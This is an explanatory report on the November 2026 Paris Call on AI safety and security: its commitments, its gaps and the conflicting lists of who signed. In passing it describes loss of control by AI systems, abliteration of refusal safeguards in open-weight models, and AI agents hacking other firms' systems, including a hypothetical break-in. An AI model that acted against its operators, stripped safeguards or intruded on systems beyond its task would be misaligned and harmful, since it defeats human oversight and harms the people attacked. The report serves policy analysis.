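# Who signed the November 2026 Paris Call on AI safety and security, and who did not

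## What is the Paris Call, and how did it come about?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. A group of governments, AI companies and civil-society organisations signed it on 9 November 2026, after a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired at the Élysée Palace in Paris. They promised to cooperate on testing advanced models, to accept responsibility for them and to warn one another of serious incidents.

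The declaration's official English title is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French title uses only *sécurité*, which covers protection against both accidents and attackers. The Dutch government published the text a day later on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

### Some terms

The declaration is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that qualified two years ago probably no longer does. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many other AI companies host models that other firms trained, adapt them for one kind of work, or sell access to them. A list of companies that signed a declaration on frontier models can therefore include firms that have never built one.

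Developers also differ in what they release. Some keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or change the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The Paris Call has a separate paragraph on safeguards for these models.

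The Paris Call is a political declaration, a public promise with no legal force. No parliament has to ratify it and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that breaks its word risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. A practical advantage of this form is that a company or research institute can sign next to a head of government, and latecomers can add their names. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, says the statement "remains open to new endorsements".

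### The meeting of 9 November

Macron held the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation, which ran on 9 and 10 November at the Palais de Chaillot. The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) describes a working session on AI security with about fifty participants by videoconference. But Macron's post on X, reproduced in full in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), says there were about fifty people "in Paris and by video".

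The main record of who took part is the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), published that evening. It lists the heads of state or government of eight countries besides France: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States took part at a lower level, through its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The United Nations and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, sent representatives. The leaders of seven AI companies also took part: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI. The communiqué names three of them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI. Stanciuc adds Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the AI safety organisation LawZero, took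 part too, as did other researchers and people from civil society.

The official lists, discussed later, disagree about Britain and Japan, whose leaders both took part. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, joined what his office described as "a call chaired by President Emmanuel Macron". He began by thanking Macron for his work on international cooperation on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, also joined online. She spoke of cyberattacks and of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she called international cooperation essential and said Japan wants to host its own AI summit soon.

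Macron gave his account of the result the same day. He named three priorities:

- better evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, done independently and in public;
- better sharing of alerts when a serious incident occurs;
- holding the developers of the models responsible.

Macron wrote that "artificial intelligence is advancing very quickly" and that the risks to collective security were real and already visible, according to the English version in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He also wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all" on the three priorities, but the signatures do not support this. Bessent took part in the discussion, yet Stanciuc reported the next day that the United States was not among the signatories. Macron may have meant that everybody in the meeting spoke in favour of the three aims, which is much weaker than a signed commitment.

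### Why taking part is not signing

A participant is anyone who joined the meeting, and a signatory is anyone who appears as a signer on an official published list. The two groups overlap a good deal, but each includes members the other lacks. Joining a video call commits a government to very little, but signing requires it to accept every sentence of a text that its opponents and its own ministries can later quote back to it.

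The United States is the clearest example of a participant that did not sign. The UN and the OECD also attended the meeting but appear on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list of signatories. Conversely, Canada named Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia as signatories, but none of them is among the seven companies whose leaders the Élysée recorded as present. Press reports easily confuse signing with taking part. Stanciuc, for example, counts all three among the "participating companies".

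Sources disagree on whether Japan signed. The Dutch government listed it as a signatory on 10 November. The next day, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on a German-language site for news from Japan that Prime Minister Takaichi had taken part but had not signed the final document.

### Preparations and invitations

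Macron had been giving AI increasing priority through the autumn. On 14 October he devoted an entire defence council to it, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026). A defence council is the closed meeting at which a French president settles military and security questions.

Six days later, the digital ministers of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies that France chaired in 2026, met online. This meeting looks like a direct source for the Paris Call. Afterwards, the French chair issued a statement that sorted the risks of frontier models into two groups, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026). The first group was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second was misuse by malicious actors, in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological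 and radiological capabilities. All of these concerns also appear in the Paris Call.

Some of the Paris Call's wording also matches the chair's statement from the October meeting. The chair's statement describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" because the models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and the Paris Call has a nearly identical sentence. Both documents also refer to the same international network of bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI. The French drafters probably worked from their October text. The United States also attended the October meeting, but that is not evidence that it agreed with the statement, because a chair's statement is issued in the chair's name and needs no signatures.

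The ministers also discussed closer coordination within the G7, including a high-level group for fast-moving events involving frontier models. They did not set up the group but left it as an option.

On 6 November, three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry to the Élysée for the following Monday, under the label "Global Tech Thinkers". By that Monday evening, the presidency was describing a larger event, with eight foreign leaders and the heads of several of the best-known AI companies. The communiqué records who attended, not who was invited, so a company's absence from it does not by itself show whether the company declined, never answered or was never invited.

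### The earlier steps that the text cites

The signatories present the Paris Call as building on earlier work, and cite the company commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul and four other items.

The oldest is the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023 to develop international rules for advanced AI. Its core is a voluntary reporting scheme in which developers describe how they follow an international code of conduct and the OECD publishes their answers. 春夏冬 reports that 19 organisations answered in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 had done so under the revised scheme by October 2026.

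The second is the G7 meeting at Evian, in the French Alps, where leaders and AI executives met on 17 June 2026. The Élysée presented the November meeting as a continuation of this one. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report written before the executives met, describes a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were due to attend, along with the heads of Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. All of those nine companies except Google DeepMind later appeared on Canada's list of signatories. The only other names on the list are Microsoft and Hugging Face. This overlap partly explains why the list includes several fairly small firms.

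At Evian, some of the governments that would sign the Paris Call in November were worried about losing access to frontier models as well as about the models' safety. The week before, the Trump administration had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern, and Anthropic had responded by suspending access for all customers. Chan reports that the episode increased fears in Europe and Canada of depending on technology that Washington could cut off. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, concluded that his country needed to "build out and diversify".

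Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, at the start of the week when national leaders address the UN General Assembly. More than twenty countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to NTB's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news agency report on the British prime minister's speech to the Assembly. In that speech, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI principles and standards, and said he would use the British presidency of the G20, the club of large economies, to seek agreement on them. France was slower to back the appeal. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* describes it as a call for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, and its headline reported that France had not signed. Seven weeks later, France organised a declaration that built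 partly on the appeal.

The last item is the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the Nordic launch. France attached some importance to it. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister looked back at the Council's work on AI, which the piece's introduction describes as unprecedented.

### Other texts with similar names

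The Paris Call is most likely to be confused with a charter published the following day, the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), on making AI safer for children. The presidency published it on 10 November, when Macron took part in a summit on childhood, also during the Peace Forum. A coalition for children's rights and protection backs the charter, which includes a programme of independent research with its own evaluation methods. According to the Élysée's summary, the pledges made at the summit were that AI tools intended for children should be tested before children use them.

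An earlier declaration, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, has a similar name. Macron launched it in November 2018, and it kept gaining supporters for years. It deals with conduct online, such as attacks on infrastructure and interference in elections. Its supporters include Google and the United States, so a search for supporters of "the Paris Call" can bring up both, although neither is on the 2026 declaration.

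On 2 December 2026, about three weeks after the meeting, the presidency published a "Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness". This call is connected to a summit of technology founders that Macron hosted that day. He also announced a public-private initiative that day to advance European research on sovereign AI, meaning AI that Europe can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

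## What does a signature promise?

The Paris Call commits different signers to different things. Some passages cover everyone who signed, others cover only "policy makers", meaning governments, and the most specific cover only "developers of frontier models". The table quotes the wording of each promise, in the order of the full English text on Government.nl.

| Subject | Who makes the promise | Operative words |
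|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers, developers | "are committed to establishing" |
| Publishing evaluation findings and creating a public repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" what is "non-sensitive" |
| Following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" |
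| Laws on who answers for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Frontier developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Independent evaluation | Frontier developers | commit to "support" it "where appropriate" |
| Means of shutting models down | Frontier developers | "commit to implement", for operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards, including from open-weight models | Frontier developers | "acknowledge the risk" |
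| Internal governance | Frontier developers | "recognize the importance"; "committed to working on" |
| Sharing information about incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" |

What a signatory promises depends largely on the verb. A signatory that commits to something announces an action that outsiders can later look for, while one that recognises or acknowledges something only states an opinion. For example, a government that recognises the need for a law does not break its word if it never proposes one.

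Before making any promises, the signatories list points on which they say they agree. They want a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework and rigorous evaluation standards. They also want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and some published versions include "verification" in that list. It is somewhat notable that AI companies endorsed the need for regulation, but any company would choose those adjectives, and the signatories do not ask for strict rules in this passage.

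### A common way of testing models

In the first commitment, the signatories say they want common technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with AI models. Without these, a developer, a government institute and an outside laboratory can test the same model in different ways and get results that nobody can compare. The signatories single out two groups of risks. One is misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other comes from models that act with growing autonomy or pursue aims their developers did not intend, and extends to loss of control.

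The signatories commit firmly to establishing the framework but are vaguer about what it will contain. The framework "would be supported by" common standards, and the public repository "could encompass" test results, risk assessments, benchmarks and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

Some of this cooperation already exists. The Paris Call mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose founding members include Australia and Canada. Those two countries have also agreed to share information on AI risks, testing methods and evaluations through their national AI safety institutes, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The Call recognises the role that such networks "can play" but gives this one no task, money or deadline. Australia is on neither official list of signatories, so any common method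 the network produces will also depend on governments that did not sign.

The promise to publish findings could be the most useful part for outsiders. With a standard format, readers could compare two companies' models on the same risk, which is difficult when each company reports in its own way. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and each publisher apparently decides which those are. There are good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen would itself be dangerous. However, findings about the gravest risks are also the most likely to be sensitive, and a company could call a merely embarrassing result sensitive too.

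### Responsibility according to role

The toughest sentence in the declaration is in the second commitment, where all signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised. Compliance must last throughout a model's life, under the authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation.

The sentence requires compliance only with standards that the authorities have set or recognised, so it has no effect where there are none. It also does not specify which country's authorities count when a company trains a model in one country and sells access to it in another. This matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American and the United States did not sign.

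The European Commission, rather than a national authority, supervises developers of general-purpose models in the European Union. According to *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter by the French AI safety group CeSIA, the Commission can demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, whether or not it signed the Paris Call.

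In their own part of the second commitment, the governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Their reasons are the interests of the people harmed and "legal certainty" for AI companies.

The EU has already withdrawn one proposal for such a law, the AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who argues for a renewed European approach. It is difficult to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. Some recent incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Three of the Paris Call's signatories, Finland, France and the Netherlands,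 belong to the EU, but their signatures do not oblige them to support a new directive.

### What frontier developers promise

Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate", but developers do not say to whom they will disclose this information, when, or in how much detail. A company could publish a long report on the day of release or brief a ministry in private. The commitment also covers only known risks, so a company that tests little will have few to disclose.

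The promise on independent evaluation is much more heavily qualified. Developers will "support" evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", by "qualified" evaluators, "as appropriate", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase is the most limiting. If a company now gives outsiders one week with a finished model, it can keep doing so and call that consistent with existing practice. The caution has some merit, because access to an unreleased model creates security risks and a new declaration should not disrupt working agreements between companies and government institutes.

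Still, the developers promise less here than in the sentence on strict compliance a few lines earlier, which they signed along with everyone else. That sentence calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without adding "where appropriate". If a critic quotes it against a company, the company will answer with the later sentence.

Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that the firms promised to permit "some independent testing", which is about right. Scott also wrote that they had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, but that overstates their promise. The firms promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping a model, but they do not say what would require them to use one, and their examples include restrictions and pauses as well as full shutdowns.

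The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, which is probably its most valuable feature. Many safety rules take effect only when a product reaches customers, but a developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before that. Developers are responsible only for operations "within their control", however, and they cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

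The next paragraph concerns open-weight models. Developers normally train a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. Abliteration undoes this by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. This takes far less computing power than training a model and leaves its other abilities largely intact. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety. They do not promise to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, or to withhold the weights if it proves easy, so a company that publishes open weights can sign without changing its next release.

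The Paris Call's wording on internal governance is weaker than it first appears. Developers "recognize the importance" that their internal rules "must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their researchers, which is weaker than promising to adopt such rules. They also commit to "working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, which a company could do for years without finishing.

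The declaration also doesn't define a frontier model, so a company that signed could decide that its models are too small or too specialised to qualify, and that none of the developers' promises apply to it.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. All signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and want to build on existing arrangements, such as those for cyberattacks.

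They have in mind a usefully broad range of incidents, including cyber incidents, serious "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals", which would cover near misses. The information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or directly between competing companies.

The signatories recognise the value of strengthening reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have not agreed to create a mechanism, or quite agreed that they need one. They do not specify how soon a company should report an incident, or to which office.

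Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the most concrete promise governments make on their own behalf, and it is easy to check whether the channels exist. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is harder, because an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement needs a law that overrides it. Companies do not promise to refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The closest they come is the passage on reporting lines that protect their researchers.

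### The next morning at a signing company

Suppose a large developer signed on Monday, 9 November. On Tuesday morning it is halfway through training a new model, and its engineers are already using an early version to write code. It plans to release the model in January.

The company does not have to disclose anything that day. Leading developers already publish a report on capabilities and risks when they release a major model, and a report in January would satisfy the declaration. If the company has an agreement with outside evaluators, it can leave the terms as they are. If it has no such agreement, it should probably seek one, since refusing all outside testing would be hard to reconcile with a promise to support it. But it could argue that testing is not yet "appropriate" for an unfinished model.

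The shutdown promise might create work for some companies. Stopping a training run is easy because an engineer can end the job. Stopping hundreds of copies of a model that are working as agents across a company's systems is harder, because somebody has to know where they are all running, be able to cut off their access, and have the authority to do it at any hour. The promise would give companies that have never rehearsed this a reason to start, while those that already have would not need to do anything more.

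Suppose one of the agents breaks into another firm's computers that night. Scott mentions that rogue agents have already tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. The company would have to follow any existing laws on cyber incidents that apply to it. The Paris Call gives it no new way to report the break-in. An engineer who thinks management is hiding the break-in could look for one of the promised government channels, but no government is required to have opened one by then.

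Signing the declaration, then, would change little for a careful developer. A careless one would need to do more to follow it, but could decide for itself how much more. The main change for both is that ministers, journalists and employees can now quote the declaration when challenging them.

### What is missing

The declaration sets no deadlines for its commitments, including the common framework, the repository and the whistleblower channels. It also has no penalties, which is normal for a political declaration, and no secretariat. Nobody has the job of hosting the repository, collecting reports or checking who has kept which promise. The signatories also do not undertake to publish reports on their own progress, which would have been an easy substitute.

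The signatories also set no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc pointed out. Such a limit might bar them from releasing a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. Another might require a company to pause training when a model reaches a certain level of ability, until the company has shown that its safeguards work.

In this respect the Paris Call is weaker than one of the texts it builds on. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI promised to define their own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat that promise or set common thresholds.

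Two signatories returned to the subject within a month. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He shared the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

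### Does the declaration lack teeth?

CeSIA thinks so, as Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. The group's writing from before the Paris Call gives a good idea of what enforcement it would want. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which develops standards for nuclear safety and sends out inspection missions. The AI agency would set common red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and check that developers respect them. CeSIA concedes that data centres differ from nuclear plants but thinks that some of the methods of control would carry over. It expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

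The Paris Call falls well short of that standard because it contains no red lines and provides for no inspectors. CeSIA also wants governments to use the powers they already have. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA, six other European organisations and several prominent researchers wrote to the president of the European Commission to urge the EU to apply its own rules.

Macron faced the same complaint after an earlier AI summit in Paris, in February 2025, when the physicist Max Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" for international cooperation. The Taipei Times (2025) commentary that quoted Tegmark also criticized the lack of a deadline for binding international laws and of clear capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. The Paris Call sets no such deadline or thresholds either.

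In Canada, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* opens by suggesting that anyone who wants to know how well the industry's voluntary standards work should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the British Columbia town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without alerting the police. The Paris Call probably would not have changed this. The signatories refer to serious cyber and AI control incidents, and a violent user is neither, although "precursor signals of serious harm" might cover one. Even then, they only recognise the value of sharing such information.

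Readers have to piece together the case for the declaration from what its supporters said and did around the meeting. In its communiqué, the French presidency presented the result as a commitment to "concrete actions". That description fits the shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, but not the passages in which the signatories merely recognise something.

A better argument is that the Paris Call is a first step. Companies and governments with very different interests now share a list of risks that later agreements can borrow. Britain's plan to take AI standards to the G20 could be the next step, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the meeting that Britain was aiming for 2027. Binding rules take years to negotiate, and a demand for penalties in November would probably have led some signatories not to sign.

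The safety organisations LawZero and SaferAI are both on the list that the Prime Minister of Canada published. This supports the argument, since neither has an obvious interest in being lenient with developers. Yoshua Bengio, who signed for LawZero, had also signed CeSIA's July letter asking the EU to enforce its law. He evidently sees no contradiction between wanting binding rules and supporting a voluntary text in the meantime.

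CeSIA's criticism and this defence can both be right. The declaration has no means of enforcement, but it may still be useful if governments follow it with something stronger. The defence is weakened by the signatories' failure to give anyone the task of following it up. European ministers were already asking for more on 1 December, when they called for a global AI safety pact after a new warning from Anthropic, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*.

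## Who signed, and why do the official lists differ?

Six governments almost certainly signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada and the Dutch government (on Government.nl) both name them as signatories. The Dutch list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but Canada's does not. Canada's list includes Sakana AI, a company the Dutch list leaves out, and four civil-society groups.

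| Name | Canada, 9 November | Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Yes | Yes |
| Sakana AI | Yes | No |
| LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | Yes | No |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

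Together the lists contain 23 names, of which 15 are on both.

The Canadian and Dutch governments probably both based their lists on one that French officials sent round. Both introduce the names with the same sentence, including the slightly odd phrase "Heads of States and Governments", and both put Norway before the Netherlands, which is alphabetical in French (Norvège, Pays-Bas) but not in English. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent lists would be, although each government can be trusted about its own signature.

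The declaration is open to new signatories, so each list shows only who had signed when an official last edited the page. The Élysée's page is the first place to check for later additions.

### The order of publication

Some of the disagreement may come down to timing. In Paris time, the relevant pages appeared as follows:

- Monday 9 November, 18:18: 10 Downing Street publishes its account of Burnham's call.
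- 19:40: the Prime Minister of Canada publishes the declaration.
- 20:35: the Élysée publishes it in English and in French, as the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).
- Tuesday 10 November, 01:28: Canada edits its page.
- 04:35: Jiji Press publishes *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*.
- 11:48: the Dutch foreign ministry publishes the declaration on Government.nl, with nine governments.
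- 21:15: Stanciuc's article appears.
- Wednesday 11 November, 09:24: Ziegler reports that Japan did not sign.

The two Canadian times assume that the prime minister's website runs on Ottawa time.

### Is the Dutch list newer, older or wrong?

The simplest explanation is that Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone signed after Canada had made its list. The Dutch page went up about ten hours after Canada's edit. Canadian officials wrote that the statement "is being updated", so they were expecting more names. Heads of government often need their ministries to clear a text before they can sign it, so it would not be surprising if three out of nine were a few hours late.

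A one-word difference in the declaration supports this explanation. The versions on Government.nl and the Élysée's English page include "verification" among the areas that need quick results, but Canada's does not. The "and" is in the right place in both wordings, so somebody probably edited the sentence on purpose. Canada published about an hour before the Élysée and may well have used a slightly older draft. Because the Dutch ministry had the same text as the Élysée, it is more likely to have had a current list of names too, though the text and the list could have arrived separately.

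The order of the countries may also be a clue to how the Dutch list was compiled. Canada's list of six countries is in French alphabetical order. The Dutch list of nine is in neither French nor English order, since French would put Royaume-Uni before Sierra Leone and English would put the Netherlands before Norway. Someone working in English who inserted three names into the six-country list would have produced exactly this order, but so would someone who wrote out all nine in English and made one mistake.

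However, a later update does not explain why the Dutch list lacks Sakana AI and all four civil-society groups, because a newer list should contain everyone on the old one unless someone withdrew. The Dutch ministry also wrote that all the signatories on its list signed on Monday 9 November, which would be wrong for a government that joined on Tuesday morning. Officials could easily have left that sentence over from an earlier list, but they may also have meant it.

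The Dutch list may be the older of the two, which would help explain the missing names. French officials could have prepared it before the meeting, with nine companies and every leader they expected on the call. If Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone then did not sign, while Sakana AI and the civil-society groups joined, Canada would have published the corrected list and the Dutch ministry would have published the draft by accident. Canada's introduction fits this account. It describes the signatories as heads of state and government "and CEOs", which is a poor description of a think tank, so somebody may have added the civil-society groups to a list that originally had none. But the ministry would have had to combine the final text with an outdated list, some fifteen hours after the Élysée had published the declaration.

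The difference could also come from a mistake about who signed. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders, according to the Élysée's communiqué, took part in the meeting. An official who mistook the attendance record for a list of signatories would have listed the same nine. But the Dutch list would also match the attendance record if every leader who took part had signed.

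The companies on the Dutch list are evidence against this kind of mistake. The list includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, although the communiqué does not record their leaders as present, and it omits Sakana AI, although its leader took part. The official who wrote the list must have had another source for the companies. Somebody at the ministry also took care to give the country's name as "the Netherlands (Kingdom of the)", close to the form that the United Nations uses.

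Stanciuc still counted six countries on Tuesday evening, more than nine hours after the Dutch page appeared. This is only weak evidence against the longer list, because a reporter relying on Canada's page would have counted six even if the list had grown since.

The best explanation is probably that the Dutch list mixes current and older information. Dutch diplomats would have followed closely which governments were signing, so their list of governments could be up to date even if they copied the companies from an earlier version and left out civil society. In that case, all 23 names are genuine. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and weaker for Japan than for Britain or Sierra Leone. Still, all three governments are on an official list, so they do not belong with those that stayed out.

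### The United Kingdom

The British account of the meeting does not mention a declaration. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham spoke about AI's potential to transform treatment for cancer and dementia, and about the need to be "clear eyed" about its risks. He also offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

This omission is very weak evidence that the prime minister did not sign, because Downing Street published its account more than an hour before Canada released the declaration and more than two hours before the Élysée did. A press office would not normally announce that the prime minister had signed a document that the host had not yet published.

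Britain attended an earlier meeting of this kind, the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but refused to sign the final declaration. The government at the time said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. These objections would be harder to make against the Paris Call, which is largely about testing, dangerous misuse and loss of control. Britain also now has a different prime minister, who has made international AI standards part of his plans for the G20.

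Britain probably signed. The Dutch foreign ministry had little reason to name a close partner as a signatory without some basis, and nothing Burnham's office published contradicts it. A British statement mentioning the signature would confirm this.

### Japan

Japan's signature is the most doubtful, because Ziegler's report that Takaichi did not sign contradicts the Dutch list. The report appeared almost 22 hours after that list, so Ziegler could have known of the list. But he could also have relied on Canada's list, which omits Japan. His headline, that Takaichi did not agree to international rules, somewhat exaggerates what signing would have meant, since the Paris Call is not binding.

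Both accounts could be true if Takaichi did not sign during the meeting and her government added Japan's name overnight. A reporter working from Monday's information would then say that she had not signed, and the Dutch ministry would correctly list her on Tuesday.

Jiji Press reported Takaichi's remarks without mentioning the declaration. This omission is more significant than Downing Street's, because the Élysée had published the text eight hours earlier. But a national news agency would usually report that the prime minister had signed an international declaration, and probably also that she had refused to, so the omission is weak evidence either way. In Jiji's report, she did not object to the text and asked for deeper international discussion of how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks.

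Japan's earlier policy fits well with signing. In April 2026 Japan and France issued a joint statement on AI, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）* summarises. The two governments stressed the need to cooperate more deeply on the safety and security risks of AI models, and set up a high-level dialogue on AI. They also agreed to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima process, which the Paris Call also cites.

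Takaichi went further at home in July, when she told a meeting of the government's AI strategy headquarters that Japan would revise its AI law and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), an account by the Japanese prime minister's office. She also promised to strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute. A government with these plans should have had little difficulty accepting the Paris Call's passages on evaluation.

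If Japan did hold back, one obstacle may have been the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties, and officials may not have wanted to pre-empt its revision. This is only a guess, and neither Takaichi's reported remarks nor the April statement with France contains such a reason.

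Japan is slightly more likely than not to have signed. The Dutch list is official and Ziegler's report is not, but the report is specific, and Canada's list is also official.

### Sierra Leone

The only evidence that Sierra Leone signed is that the Dutch list includes it and its leader attended the meeting. Its inclusion still helps in judging the Dutch list as a whole. An official guessing at the signatories might have added Britain and Japan, but would hardly have thought of Sierra Leone. The official must have taken the name from a document, either a list of signatories or a record of who took part.

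Signing would also have required little of Sierra Leone. It has no frontier developers to supervise, so its government's most demanding practical commitment would be to offer whistleblowers a confidential channel. The signatories want to make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". That would help a government that cannot afford to test advanced models itself, and could explain why Sierra Leone wanted to take part.

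Sierra Leone probably signed, and Britain is about equally likely to have done so. The argument for Britain is based partly on its prime minister's statements about AI standards, while the argument for Sierra Leone is mostly that it had no obvious reason to refuse.

### Sakana AI and the civil-society groups

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, very probably signed. Its leader took part in the meeting, and the Prime Minister of Canada names it among the companies. It was also connected to the French effort through Current AI, a public-interest AI organisation that started at the 2025 Paris summit. In their joint statement in April, the Japanese and French governments welcomed a memorandum of understanding between Sakana AI and Current AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

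The simplest explanation for the Japanese company's absence from the Dutch list is that the ministry used an older list of companies or dropped the name by accident. The company could have withdrawn overnight, but nothing suggests that it did. Canada's list includes the company but not Japan, and the Dutch list does the reverse. This is probably a coincidence, since a company can sign even if its government doesn't.

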